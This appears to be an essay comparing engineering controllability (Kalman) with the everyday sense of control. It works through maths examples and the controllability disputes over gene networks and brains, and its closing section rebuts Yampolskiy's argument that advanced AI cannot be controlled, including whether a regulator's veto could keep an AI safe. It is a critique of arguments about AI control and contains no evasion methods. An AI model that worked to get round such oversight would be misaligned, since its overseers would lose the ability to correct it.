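The best evidence that the engineering and everyday senses of "control" are related comes from the chapter on control and self-control in *Elbow Room*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 book on free will. In his definition, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. Dennett was analysing the everyday notion, but his definition has the same structure as Kalman's. For every state in a certain range, A can do something to bring B to it.

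A precise account of "can" makes the resemblance closer. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave one in a draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), drawing on work he had published with Patrick Hayes in 1969. McCarthy considers a network of simple machines that exchange signals. One machine can put another in a given state by a given time if some sequence of signals from the first would do so, even if it in fact sends different signals. He wanted robots to reason in this way. A robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder should conclude that it can do either first, and then choose the ceiling to avoid getting paint on its feet, rather than conclude that it is a deterministic device and can do only what it is fated to do. McCarthy complained that Dennett never became this concrete. With McCarthy's "can", Dennett's definition requires that for every normal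 state of B that A might want, some sequence of signals from A puts B there. Apart from the word "normal" and the reference to wanting, this is very nearly Kalman controllability.

But everyday control needs a stronger "can" than McCarthy's. Every combination lock has a sequence of turns that opens it, and in McCarthy's sense a burglar who does not know the combination can perform it. Few people would say that the burglar controls the safe. Shepherd makes the same point in *The Contours of Control* with Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. Frankie's input reached the target, but he lacked control because he could not do it again if the ball came in an inch higher or a mile an hour faster. Shepherd therefore measures control by the rate of success across many varied circumstances. A darts player who hits the bullseye 11 times in 100 has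 a little control over hitting it, and more over landing within an inch, which he manages 46 times.

Dennett's definition covers this if "can" means "can reliably", and Dennett would probably have welcomed the change. The abstract of a later lecture, Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, separates causing from controlling and cites ballistic trajectories and remote control. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but, unlike the pilot of a radio-controlled aeroplane, cannot correct its course in flight.

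With "can" strengthened in this way, the definition fits a driver well. On a dry road, a driver can bring the car to any lane and any speed within its normal range. When the car skids on ice, turning the wheel no longer selects where it goes, and people say that the driver has lost control. Dennett needs the word "normal" because nobody says a driver lacks control just because the car cannot fly. The definition also rightly leaves out harm, since a driver who rams a gate on purpose is in full control of the car. But people also expect a driver to stay in the lane when the wind gusts, which Kalman controllability does not require. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, describes control this way, as keeping a state very close to the preferred one whatever the size of the disturbance, though a real driver or heater can do this only up to some size. Keeping to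 a lane is then a case of preventive control, in which the bad set is everything outside the lane.

The parent of a three-year-old in a supermarket is a harder case, because Dennett's definition demands more than the everyday sense of control does. Hungry, asleep, giggling and furious are all normal states of a small child, and no parent can produce whichever of them they want. Yet parents often have their children under control, in the sense that the child does not pull jars off the shelves or run into the car park, and stops when told. Most people would be alarmed by a parent who could put a child into any state at will, and a decent parent would not want that much control. A 1992 issue of Closed Loop, a periodical about people as control systems, says that a hammer's user can control it perfectly without conflict because it has no wants, but that treating a daughter the same way is likely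 to cause conflict.

A prison guard has even less of the power that Dennett describes. The guard cannot make the prisoners cheerful, hard-working or sorry, and may not be able to make them eat. When people say that the guards are in control, they mean that nobody escapes and nobody gets hurt. A good wall prevents escapes whatever the prisoners want and however cleverly they plan. When newspapers report that guards have lost control, the prison has entered a state that the guards were there to prevent. In Rescher's terms, the guard and a prisoner each hold a valve. The guard can lock the workshop and the prisoner can refuse to work, so either can prevent the work but neither can assure it alone.

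A defender of Dennett could reply that B is badly chosen. Guards claim to control whether the gate is open, not the prisoners' moods, and they can put the gate in either of its two normal states. This is fair, and a similar reply works for the parent, who controls where the child is but not how the child feels. But it saves the definition by replacing the prisoners' whole state with the one feature that matters to the guards, and we find that feature by asking what the guards need to prevent. A proof that no guard can bring the prisoners to every possible state would not show whether the wall will hold.

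## Why neither property implies the other

Kalman controllability and preventive control can each hold without the other, and they can also both hold or both fail. The arithmetic of systems much simpler than a prison shows why.

### Every state within reach, and no way to stay safe

Let a state x change once a minute by the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

where the disturbance d can have any size up to 3 in either direction. The controller knows x but has to choose u before learning d. The bad states are those outside the range from −2 to 2.

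Kalman's definition leaves out disturbances, so d is zero when we test for controllability. The system is controllable because the input u = x₁ − x₀ takes it from any start x₀ to any target x₁ in a single step. But with disturbances, no policy can guarantee that it stays safe. Whatever input the controller chooses, the next state can lie anywhere from c − 3 to c + 3, where c = x + u. This interval has length 6 and the safe range has length 4, so part of the interval is always outside the safe range.

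The controller lacks information here. If it measured d before choosing u, the input u = −x − d would hold the state at exactly zero. And if disturbances never exceeded 2, the policy u = −x would be enough.

A limit on the input makes matters worse. Let u lie between −1 and 1, and let disturbances reach only 1.25. An adversary who always pushes outwards can then drive the state from 0 to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 and, at the fifth step, 2.25, even though the controller pushes back with full force from the second step on. (At the first step the controller doesn't yet know which way to push.) Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, give a general version of this calculation. They assume a linear system that passes the rank test and derive how large the disturbances must be to defeat every policy. For the system above, with inputs up to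 U, disturbances up to D and a safe range from −R to R, no policy can guarantee safety for k steps if

D > (R + (k − 1)U) / k

With R = 2 and U = 1, the right-hand side is 1.25 for four steps and 1.2 for five, which is why the adversary needed five. The right-hand side approaches U as k grows, so a wider safe range only delays the harm. If the state also doubles at every step, a disturbance just over half of U is enough, because each push doubles before the controller can respond. Trodden and colleagues also consider a cart that receives a push at regular intervals. Any disturbance stronger than the controller's strongest push eventually drives the cart out of bounds, though the exact threshold is slightly lower. They have cyber-attacks in mind, and under their conditions an operator who detects the attack still cannot keep the system safe.

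Safety can fail without any disturbance. Suppose the system x′ = x + u, with u limited to between −1 and 1, starts at x = 2. Even the strongest push back, u = −1, gives x = 1 + eᵗ, which passes 10 after about 2.2 units of time. If the bad states begin at 10, nobody can prevent the harm. This counterexample is looser than the previous one because the limit on u makes the system uncontrollable, though it still passes the rank test. An engineer who ran only that test would miss the danger.

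A controllable system can be impossible to keep within a set of safe states, even with unlimited inputs and no disturbances. The cart on its frictionless rail can pass through position 0 at one metre per second but cannot stay in that state, because it can remain only in states of rest. Suppose the safe states are those within 10 centimetres of the zero mark with a forward speed of at least 0.9 metres per second. None of these is a state of rest, and the cart leaves them in less than a quarter of a second, whatever the input.

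In another example, from Sontag, the difficulty is the route. A point circles a centre at a fixed rate, and the input changes only its distance from the centre:

θ′ = 1

ρ′ = uρ

For any two spots away from the centre, some input takes the point from one to the other. But to end up slightly further out in the same direction, the point has to go all the way round the centre. If the bad states form a line from the centre outwards, like a wall across a running track, the point hits it within one lap whatever the input.

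### Part of the state out of reach, and no harm done

In the two rooms with equal cooling rates, the temperature difference D follows D′ = −D whatever the input. Suppose the only danger is that a rigid pipe running through both rooms cracks if the difference exceeds 5 degrees. If the difference starts at 3 degrees, it will shrink regardless of the input, so nobody can use the input to crack the pipe.

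Moderate disturbances don't change this. If sunshine on one room pushes the difference D up by at most 5 degrees an hour, then D′ is at most −D + 5. This bound is zero when D reaches 5 degrees, so D rises no further. Stronger sunshine could crack the pipe, and the owner couldn't prevent it because the dial has no effect on D.

Doing nothing works just as well in this example, so the owner may not seem to be preventing anything. Suppose, then, that it is −5 °C outdoors, both rooms start at 20 °C, and the pipe also bursts if either room falls to freezing point. With the unit off, both rooms reach freezing point in about 1.6 hours. A thermostat that keeps them at 20 °C prevents the pipe from bursting, even though the system is no more controllable than before.

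Adding rooms makes the system less controllable but no less safe. If one unit blows the same air into a hundred rooms with equal cooling rates, it can control only their average temperature. Nobody can control the other 99 independent temperature differences, but they all shrink to zero, and one thermostat still protects the pipes. The number of uncontrollable quantities is therefore a poor measure of danger.

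Sometimes a system is safe because it is uncontrollable. Sontag considers x′ = −x + u, with u strictly between −1 and 1. The state cannot go from 0 to 2, because it falls whenever it is above 1, whatever the input. If harm begins at 2, a careless or malicious operator who starts at 0 cannot cause it. Sontag also proves, more generally, that a linear system with a limited input can reach every state from zero only if none of its natural motions dies away. A system that tends to settle down by itself therefore has states that limited inputs cannot reach from zero. This is useful if those states are harmful, but a problem if somebody needs to reach them.

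### Neither property, or both

Both properties fail in the system

x₁′ = u

x₂′ = x₂

if the bad states are those with x₂ above 10. The input moves x₁ anywhere but never affects x₂, which grows from 1 to 10 in 2.3 units of time. Suppose instead that only x₁ can do harm, by exceeding 10. Then a controller can hold x₁ at zero for ever while x₂ runs off. The equations are the same and the system is equally uncontrollable, but now it is safe.

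The cart with unlimited force and no disturbances has both properties if the danger is hitting a buffer at either end of the rail. When it rolls at 3 metres per second towards a buffer 1 metre away, braking harder than 4.5 metres per second squared stops it in time. A shorter distance requires harder braking, but with unlimited force the cart can always brake hard enough. If it could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 4.5 metres to stop and would hit the buffer.

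### What controllability does guarantee

These examples rule out an inference from one property to the other in general, but under extra conditions controllability does bear on safety. The main link runs through feedback. Let the input be a weighted sum of the measured state, u = Kx, where K is a table of weights that the designer chooses. The system then follows

x′ = (A + BK)x

and the *eigenvalues* of the matrix A + BK determine how fast its natural motions grow, die away or oscillate. An eigenvalue of −2, for example, belongs to a motion that shrinks like e^(−2t). Engineers also call these numbers *poles*, and choosing K to set them is *pole placement*. As Kalman's lectures note, a designer can choose the poles freely exactly when the system is controllable. (Complex poles have to come in conjugate pairs.) Engineers already knew this for systems with one input, and Wonham (1967), in *On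 Pole Assignment in Multi-Input Controllable Linear Systems*, proved it for several. It follows that feedback can stabilize any controllable linear system, including one that would otherwise run off exponentially.

For the cart, the feedback u = −2x₁ − 3x₂ gives poles at −1 and −2, so the cart comes back to rest at the zero mark from any start. But it may do damage on the way. If it passes the zero mark at 3 metres per second, it runs on for another 75 centimetres before turning back, so it falls off if the rail ends after 50 centimetres. Doubling both poles shortens the overrun to 37.5 centimetres but raises the initial braking from 9 to 18 metres per second squared. It also doubles the cart's top speed when returning from rest at a given distance, so it would be a bad choice if speed were the danger.

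Pole placement also assumes an accurate linear model, exact knowledge of the state, inputs of any size and no disturbances. Each assumption can be relaxed to some extent:

- **The model.** Many nonlinear systems behave almost linearly near a state of rest. If the linear approximation there is controllable, Sontag shows, some input leads between any two states close enough to the state of rest without taking the system far from it. Further away, the result guarantees nothing.
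- **Knowledge of the state.** The journal version of Wonham's paper includes a matching condition for the existence of an *observer*, a device that estimates the state from measurements. Measurement errors still matter. In the system that changes once a minute, the policy u = −x only just copes with disturbances of up to 2, and an error of 0.5 in measuring x could put the next state at 2.5. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, design feedback that guarantees safety despite disturbances to both the input and the observations, where such a guarantee is possible.
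- **Limits and disturbances.** Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, asks when feedback can keep a state in a given region for ever, whatever the disturbances. For a linear system that is stabilizable, he shows that large enough inputs can confine the state to some ellipsoid, a region shaped like a stretched ball.

The result about ellipsoids comes closest to showing that controllability implies preventive control, but it shows only that the state can be kept within some region. When disturbances reach 3 in the once-a-minute system, u = −x keeps the state between −3 and 3, and no policy can keep it within a narrower range. That range is wider than the safe range, which runs from −2 to 2.

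A *controlled invariant set* is a region in which some policy can keep the state once it starts there. Bertsekas proves that a controller can keep a system in the safe region from at least one starting state exactly when that region contains such a set. Finding one requires knowing the disturbances, the limits on the input and the unsafe states, none of which appears in the rank test. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that a controlled invariant set remains one if the input limits are loosened or the disturbances get smaller. Kalman controllability does not depend on the size of the disturbances.

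### When an unsteerable part is dangerous

The rank test reveals that the input misses something but not whether the missing part grows or dies away. The *Hautus test* does. For each eigenvalue λ of A, at least one weighted sum z of the state's quantities obeys an equation of its own,

z′ = λz + bu

where b is the same weighted sum of the entries of B. (With several inputs, b has one entry for each, and λ and z may be complex.) Such a sum is a *mode* of the system. If b is zero, the input drops out, and z grows or shrinks at the rate λ no matter what anyone does. A linear system is controllable exactly when no mode has b = 0. In matrix form, the test is whether λI − A and B, placed side by side, have rank n for every eigenvalue λ.

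In the two equal rooms, the temperature difference is a mode with λ = −1 and b = 1 − 1 = 0, so it is unsteerable but dies away. In the system with x₂′ = x₂, the mode is x₂ itself, with λ = 1 and b = 0, and it grows. Feedback cannot change either mode, because an input that has no effect on z still has none when a thermostat sets it. Feedback can place all the other poles freely, as Sontag proves. It follows, as Wonham concludes, that linear feedback can stabilize a system if and only if the input can steer all its unstable modes. Here, a mode is unstable unless it dies away, that is, unless λ has a negative real part. The equal rooms meet Wonham's condition without being controllable.

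An uncontrollable mode that neither grows nor dies away also blocks stabilization, though it may be harmless. For example, the gap between the two carts that receive the same pushes can't be corrected, but it stays constant as long as the carts move at the same speed. If a gust of wind hits one cart, their speeds differ slightly and the gap steadily widens or closes. If it closes, no push that acts equally on both carts can prevent a collision.

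An unsteerable mode that persists or grows is not necessarily dangerous either, because a steerable quantity may be able to offset its effect on the quantity that does the harm. Nobody at a harbour can steer the tide, and it doesn't die away, so the sea and the harbour's flood gate together form a system that is neither controllable nor stabilizable. But flooding depends on whether the sea stands higher than the gate, and the harbour authority can raise the gate. The height of the gate above the sea is output controllable even though the sea's own height is not. The authority can prevent floods if the gate rises fast enough and high enough for every possible tide, which depends on the motor, the gate and the weather. Raising the gate doesn't protect a house on the beach outside it, where the unsteerable tide itself does the damage.

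## An earlier dispute over full controllability in gene networks

A cell's genes could in principle be active in an enormous number of combinations, but a biologist who wants to turn a skin cell into a nerve cell cares about very few of those combinations. In May 2011 *Nature* published a calculation that seemed to show that gene networks are extremely hard to control. Five months later it published an objection that laboratories were already controlling them.

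### How many genes full control takes

Some genes produce proteins called transcription factors, which raise or lower the activity of other genes. On a map of these effects, each gene is a node with a link to each gene it regulates. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how many separate outside signals it would take to make such a network controllable in Kalman's sense. They wrote that Kalman's definition "agrees with our intuitive notion of control", and compared this kind of control to a driver using the pedals and steering wheel to make a car go where they want.

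Their model was the linear equation x′ = Ax + Bu, with A now holding the strengths of the links. Nobody had measured most of these strengths, so they could not apply the rank test directly and instead used *structural controllability*, a notion from 1974. A network has this property if some choice of strengths for its existing links makes it pass the rank test. It then passes for almost every choice, since failure again requires an exact coincidence. Missing links, however, stay fixed at exactly zero in every choice.

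The number of signals follows from the *maximum matching*, which is the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node that no link in this set points to needs its own signal. If there is no such node, one signal is enough. In a chain, where gene 1 regulates gene 2, gene 2 regulates gene 3 and so on, all the links belong to the matching, so only gene 1 needs a signal. In a star of N genes, one hub regulates all the others. Every link starts at the hub, so the matching can contain only one link, and the N − 1 genes it doesn't point to each need a signal.

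A star with two outer genes shows why the count is so high. If the hub's activity is x₁, the model gives

x₂′ = ax₁

x₃′ = bx₁

so bx₂ − ax₃ never changes, whatever the controller does to the hub. This is the same fault as in the two rooms that shared a heater and had equal cooling rates, except that here the unsteerable quantity stays constant instead of dying away.

Real gene networks contain many such hubs. Liu and colleagues found that full control of a yeast network of 4,441 genes would take separate signals to 96.5 per cent of the nodes. The share was 82.1 per cent on a smaller map of yeast, and 89.1 and 75.1 per cent on two maps of the bacterium *E. coli*. The team summarised these results as roughly 80 per cent. They had expected gene networks to need a smaller share than social networks, because gene networks exist to control what happens in a cell, whereas people tend to resist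 control. Yet in a network of 77 people at a manufacturing company, a signal to one person was enough. The share was two-thirds in a network of votes among Wikipedia users, but several social networks had some of the lowest shares of all.

### Cells that change type

In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, Müller and Schuppert (2011) pointed to experiments that had already turned fibroblasts, a kind of connective-tissue cell, into neurons, heart muscle cells and cells resembling liver cells. This *reprogramming* took extra activity from only one to five transcription factors, out of about 30,000 genes. They attributed this to large groups of genes rising and falling in activity together, so that five to fifteen patterns of activity are enough to describe most observable cell types. They suggested that controllability in biological systems should mean the ability to reach the states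 that are biologically possible.

Müller and Schuppert also wrote that five or fewer genes are enough to "fully control" a biological system. The experiments don't support this in Kalman's sense, since nobody had put a cell into an arbitrary combination of gene activities. They do support it if full control means producing the known cell types, but then the claim doesn't conflict with the 80 per cent figure. Müller and Schuppert seem to have noticed this, because they described the contradiction as only apparent.

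In their reply, Liu and colleagues agreed that reprogramming and full control are different tasks. They described stable cell types as *attractors*, states or repeating cycles that a system settles into by itself from anywhere nearby, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. Reprogramming moves a cell from one valley to another, which may take far fewer signals than being able to move it to any point on the landscape. In the star, driving only the hub is enough if the differences between the outer genes don't matter.

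The reply also conceded that the 80 per cent figure depended partly on poor maps of the networks. In the model, the share of nodes that need a signal falls exponentially as the average number of links per node rises. If the true networks had ten times as many links as the maps, the share would fall to about 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. This estimate is rough, and applying the same rule to each of the four gene networks gives results from 6 to 70 per cent.

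Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, later counted the nodes that must be controlled to bring a network to a desired attractor. Their controller overrides some nodes, as a drug or a gene edit might, and makes them behave as they would in that attractor. The rest of the network then settles into it, provided that the overridden nodes include at least one in every feedback loop and every node that no other node influences. The method works for a broad class of nonlinear systems, even if nobody knows their exact equations. Gene regulatory networks needed overrides at 1 to 18 per cent of their nodes, compared with 75 to 96 per cent for full control.

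Networks of people within organisations showed the opposite pattern, needing signals to at most about 4 per cent of their nodes for full control but overrides at more than half to reach every attractor. Zañudo and colleagues attribute this reversal to loops. Full control in the linear model does not require a separate signal for each loop, but their method has to break every loop, and people who all influence one another form many of them. The two counts also assume different equations and kinds of intervention, so the change of target may not explain the whole difference.

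Later work on models of particular cells also found that reprogramming was easy. *Is genetic reprogramming a game of "Guess Who?"* (ASU News, 2021) describes a study of 49 models of processes such as cell death, cell division and the effects of cancer. In every model, forcing the behaviour of a few components was enough to guarantee a desired final state.

Another advantage of attractors as targets is that the system stays there without further help. Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, notes that holding a network in an arbitrary state generally requires acting on most of its variables, unless that state is already stable. He adds that asking about arbitrary states makes little sense for most real networks, since many of those states lie outside the range in which the system can function. For example, some combinations of gene activities would kill a living cell.

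### From thousands of signals to one

The large count also relied on the unrealistic assumption that a node's activity stays constant unless another node or the controller changes it. Real proteins break down, and real neurons return to their resting level. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011), Cowan, Chastain and colleagues added a term −pᵢxᵢ to the equation of each node i, so that its activity decays at its own rate pᵢ. With this change, every network needed only one signal for full control, including the larger yeast network, which had previously needed about 4,290.

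The proof starts with one signal connected to every node, the strength of all links between nodes set to zero, and a different rate of decay for each node. This is the example of the two rooms with different cooling rates, extended to one room per node, and it passes the rank test for the same reason. A network that passes for one choice of strengths passes for almost all of them, so the real network almost certainly passes too. In terms of matching, each decay term acts as a link from a node to itself. These links form a complete matching, so no node needs its own signal.

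A single signal may still have to reach many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that a network can have one "driver" that connects directly to every node. Cowan and colleagues reduced the number of connections by attaching the signal only to a smallest set of nodes from which links lead to all the others. But they called the conclusion that one signal controls any real network "neither reasonable nor practical", and took it as a reason to doubt the method. They argued that almost every system is controllable, so engineers should ask whether a system is *almost uncontrollable*, meaning that moving it between some states takes excessively large inputs. They also noted that one signal can hold only one quantity at a chosen value, however many it can steer.

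Liu and colleagues' assumption is reasonable in some cases. Cowan and colleagues accept that a controller who acts much faster than the nodes decay can ignore the decay. The rank test cannot account for this, because it treats a tiny rate of decay as entirely different from none. A modelling choice that hardly affects a network's behaviour over a short time can therefore change the number of signals needed from thousands to one.

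### Networks that pass the test but cannot be steered

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tried to compute the control signals that the rank test guarantees exist. They generated random linear networks, typically with 100 nodes, that passed the test with a single input. For each pair of starting and target states they picked, they computed the minimum-energy input and counted the attempt as a success if the computed path ended within a millionth of a unit of the target.

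With few inputs, every attempt failed. The success rate jumped from almost zero to almost 100% once the inputs drove about a fifth of the nodes, and the jump was sharper in larger networks. Choosing the best-connected or worst-connected nodes instead of random ones made hardly any difference. More precise arithmetic would help only a little, because the calculation's sensitivity to rounding errors grows exponentially as inputs are removed.

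A chain of nodes shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose that only the first node receives an input, each node's activity sets the rate of change of the next, and the task is to raise the last node from 0 to 1 in one unit of time and leave all the others at 0. With two nodes, this is the cart from the section on Kalman controllability, and the least energy required is 12. With three nodes it is 720, and with ten it is about 6 × 10²¹. Yet the chain passes the rank test as clearly as any system can, because, as Sun and Motter show, its controllability matrix is the identity matrix.

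The paths were also very long, even to nearby targets. When the inputs drove 15 of 100 nodes and the target was a hundredth of a unit away, the average path was about 100,000 units long. Such detours are unavoidable when some variables receive no direct input. A cart rolling forwards at one metre per second can reach a point one millimetre behind it at the same forward speed only by braking, rolling back past that point and speeding up again. In a real cell or brain, a long detour may leave the region where the linear equations hold, and the calculated input then no longer has the predicted effect.

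These experiments do not show that reprogramming is hard. Sun and Motter required the system to reach arbitrary states precisely, using an input calculated in advance, whereas a biologist only needs to move the cell into the range of states from which it will settle into the desired type by itself.

### One region of the brain

Neuroscientists had a similar argument a few years later, but this time the formal result was favourable. In *Controllability of structural brain networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) mapped the nerve-fibre connections between 234 brain regions in eight adults and applied a linear model. They concluded that the brain is "theoretically controllable" through any single region. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was positive on average, but only about 2.5 × 10⁻²³. Its inverse gives the energy needed to move the system in the direction that requires the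 most energy, so they added that the brain is extremely hard to control this way in practice. They also proposed that network controllability might be a mechanism of *cognitive control*, which is psychologists' term for abilities such as holding attention and suppressing impulses, but admitted that it was unclear how the two were related.

Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, objected that a value of 2.5 × 10⁻²³ with a standard deviation of 4.8 × 10⁻²³ is indistinguishable from zero. They added that even if the value were truly above zero, control from one region would take an energy of around 10²³. In four other brain datasets, they found that control required between 16 and 28 per cent of the regions.

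Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019), in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, replied that any positive eigenvalue, however small, is enough for formal controllability. They cited a proof by Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks*, that the wiring of these networks makes them controllable from any single region for almost all connection strengths. They said the numbers of regions that Tu and colleagues had counted reflected an arbitrary limit on energy, but agreed that brain networks are "practically uncontrollable from one region". Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Controllability*, answered that only practical controllability matters, especially to anyone who hopes to treat patients by stimulating the brain. The two sides still disagreed about whether formal controllability was worth reporting.

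They also disagreed about whether the measures reveal anything specific to brains. Gu and colleagues had scored each region by how easily it could move the brain to nearby or to remote states, but the scores closely tracked the total strength of the region's connections (correlations of 0.91 and −0.99). Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in randomly rewired networks. Rubinov (2025), in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*, has since shown mathematically that such scores are, at least approximately, simple statistics of a region's connection strengths, which supports the sceptics.

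Researchers have not abandoned the theory. *A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025) still treats the energy needed, and whether it is safe for a patient, as unsettled. In *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes*, Sale, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing which regions to drive in 70 people's brain networks. The energy needed differed by only about 0.2 per cent on average, but one choice took less energy to reach states that involve the visual cortex, and the other took less to reach states that involve areas for movement and association. Whether a choice of regions is good therefore depends on which states somebody wants to reach, and an average over all directions does not show this.

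People who took Kalman's test as a measure of practical control were misled in both directions. The 80 per cent figure made cells look almost impossible to control, although biologists were already reprogramming them with a few genes. The test requires that every state be reachable, which is too strict when only a few states matter. The single brain region looked like a way to steer the whole brain, but the energy required put that out of reach, and the test doesn't account for effort.

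## How arguments for uncontrollable AI use the word

The disputes over genes and brains were about what a controller could achieve, but some writers on AI cite the same property as a reason to think that people will lose control. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy (2022), for example, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He draws part of his support from thirteen fields, beginning with control theory.

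### From control theory to superintelligence

Yampolskiy lists uncontrollability among control theory's "well-known impossibility results relevant to AI control". He defines controllability as the capability to "move a system around its entire configuration space using a control signal", which is Kalman's property stated informally. He adds that some states cannot be reached with any signal, and that perfect control may be impossible even for fairly simple systems. He concludes that control theory applies directly to superintelligence, because engineers can redesign any controlled system to have a decision-making part and a separate regulator.

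He does not spell out the remaining steps, but he presents the passage as evidence that AI is uncontrollable. It supports that conclusion only if something like this argument works:

1. Some systems are uncontrollable.
2. Control theory applies to superintelligent AI.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is uncontrollable.
4. Therefore humanity cannot remain safely in control of it.

Suppose "uncontrollable" has Kalman's meaning throughout. Line 1 is true, since the two rooms with equal cooling rates are an example. Line 2 is true at least in the sense that an AI has a state and receives inputs. But line 3 does not follow, because control theory also applies to the cart on its rail, which is controllable. Line 4 does not follow from line 3 either, because line 3 means only that there is some state no input can bring the AI to.

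In the everyday sense, line 1 means that people cannot keep some systems from doing harm. This is also true, as in the earlier example of x′ = x + u with a limited input, but it is not what control engineers mean by "uncontrollable". Line 3 still does not follow, because the argument moves from "some systems" to "this system" without justification. This fault is separate from the ambiguity in "uncontrollable".

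A defender might repair the first by showing that advanced AI in particular lacks Kalman's property. This is probably easy, since any AI that people influence only by typing is likely to have internal states that no typing can produce. But little would follow from this, as one of Yampolskiy's own examples shows. He describes a program that plays tic-tac-toe and does not learn as "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", yet it is not controllable in the sense he defines later. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold either mark, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, but only 5,478 can arise in legal play. No move can turn a full board back into an empty one. If the program never loses, its opponent also cannot reach any position in which the opponent has won.

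Yampolskiy could answer that he meant control by the programmer, who can rewrite the code, and not by the opponent. That reading is reasonable, but it makes controllability depend on what counts as the input, and in his passage on control theory he does not specify who sends the control signal to a superintelligence or what the signal can change. The simpler explanation is that he calls the program controllable in the everyday sense, because it does what its makers intended and nothing else.

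Yampolskiy's reason for line 2 is, if anything, encouraging, because a separate regulator that checked every decision before it took effect would give people a veto, which Rescher called negative control. If doing nothing were always safe, a reliable veto would keep the AI out of bad states even if nobody could steer it to a chosen state. Yampolskiy doubts that people could build such a regulator for a superintelligence, because they could not model the system well enough. His argument is about regulation, which has its own theorems on the variety of responses a regulator needs, and it does not rely on Kalman's property.

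### What the cited theorems prove

Yampolskiy's citations for uncontrollability are two short notes from an engineering journal. Klamka's *Uncontrollability of composite systems* (1974) gives sufficient conditions for a system made of two connected linear systems to be uncontrollable. The two are connected either in tandem, so that the output of one is the input of the other, or in a feedback loop.

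A variation on the two rooms shows how a tandem connection can fail. Suppose that the rooms share a unit and cool at rates 1 and 2, which makes them controllable. Now let half of the air that enters room 2 come from room 1 instead of from outdoors:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u

x₂′ = −2x₂ + x₁ + u

Room 2 receives x₁ + u as its input, which is the warmth of room 1 plus the effect of the unit. Each room is controllable by itself, but the pair is not. For the pair, B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1), so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. The input cancels out of the temperature difference, which obeys (x₁ − x₂)′ = −2(x₁ − x₂) at any dial setting. If the share of air from room 1 were slightly more or less than half, the pair would be controllable.

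Klamka's result therefore has the form "if two systems fit together in a certain way, the whole is uncontrollable". Applying it to an AI would require showing that the AI consists of two linear systems that meet the conditions, and Yampolskiy does not attempt this. Under unobservability, he cites Klamka's companion note, *Uncontrollability and unobservability of composite systems* (1973), which gives similar conditions for systems connected in parallel. The two rooms with equal cooling rates are connected in parallel, because both receive the same input.

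Sezer and Hüseyin (1979) address the opposite problem. They give a sufficient condition under which a network of linear systems can be made controllable by adding simple feedback within each one. The network can have any number of systems, connected in any pattern, provided that each system is controllable and observable by itself. In the example, a small unit that cools room 2 in proportion to that room's temperature is enough. If it adds −kx₂ to the second equation, AB becomes (−1, −1 − k), which is independent of (1, 1) for every nonzero k. Together, the papers show when a connection destroys controllability and how to restore it. Neither result gives a reason to expect that complicated systems in general are uncontrollable.

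Yampolskiy's other citation is a two-page 1965 note by Wang on invariance, uncontrollability and unobservability in dynamical systems. No correct theorem can show that all dynamical systems are uncontrollable, because the cart is a counterexample. Any correct theorem about uncontrollability must therefore have conditions, and anyone who applies it to AI has to show that AI meets them.

### Does the argument need to be a proof?

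Yampolskiy could reply that he did not offer the passage as a proof. He calls the results from other fields "additional evidence", alongside a proof of his own, the judgement of experts and a record of AI failures. Evidence doesn't have to settle a question alone, but it does have to be more likely to hold if the conclusion is true than if it is false. The existence of uncontrollable linear systems is a mathematical fact that holds whether or not people can keep AI safe, so it does not support either answer, even when combined with other facts of the same kind.

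A looser version of the reply has some force. Every field that studies control seems to discover limits, so the control of AI probably has limits too. But the Apollo programme adopted Kalman's theory, limits included, and still landed people on the Moon. Safety depends on where the limits of AI control lie, and we can't infer their location from the fact that other fields have found limits.

Elsewhere in the same article, Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that solving the AI control problem will require solving sub-problems known to be unsolvable, so a solution would imply that established results are wrong. Applied to Kalman's property, this would mean that an AI has to be controllable in Kalman's sense before anyone can keep it safe. That requirement does not hold for systems in general. In the hundred rooms, a single thermostat protected the pipes without contradicting any theorem, even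 though nobody could control 99 temperature differences.

People sympathetic to Yampolskiy disagree about how much his survey of other fields matters. von Wendt and Ellen summarised his paper for the online forum LessWrong and kept only one theorem from control theory, about regulators and models, so they could evidently state his case without Kalman's property. Linda Linsefors, who sent feedback on the summary, thought it undersold the survey, which she considered one of the most important parts of the paper. If she is right, each result in the survey needs its own check, and the one about Kalman's property does not support Yampolskiy's conclusion.

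### Full control and enough control

A second defence of Yampolskiy's argument relies on the word "fully". He concludes that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled, and his main argument concerns "complete control". If full control means being able to put the AI into every possible state, then the step from Kalman's property to his conclusion is valid, because a system with unreachable states is not under full control. But few people would dispute this conclusion, and it gives no reason to worry, since in this sense nobody fully controls even the tic-tac-toe program.

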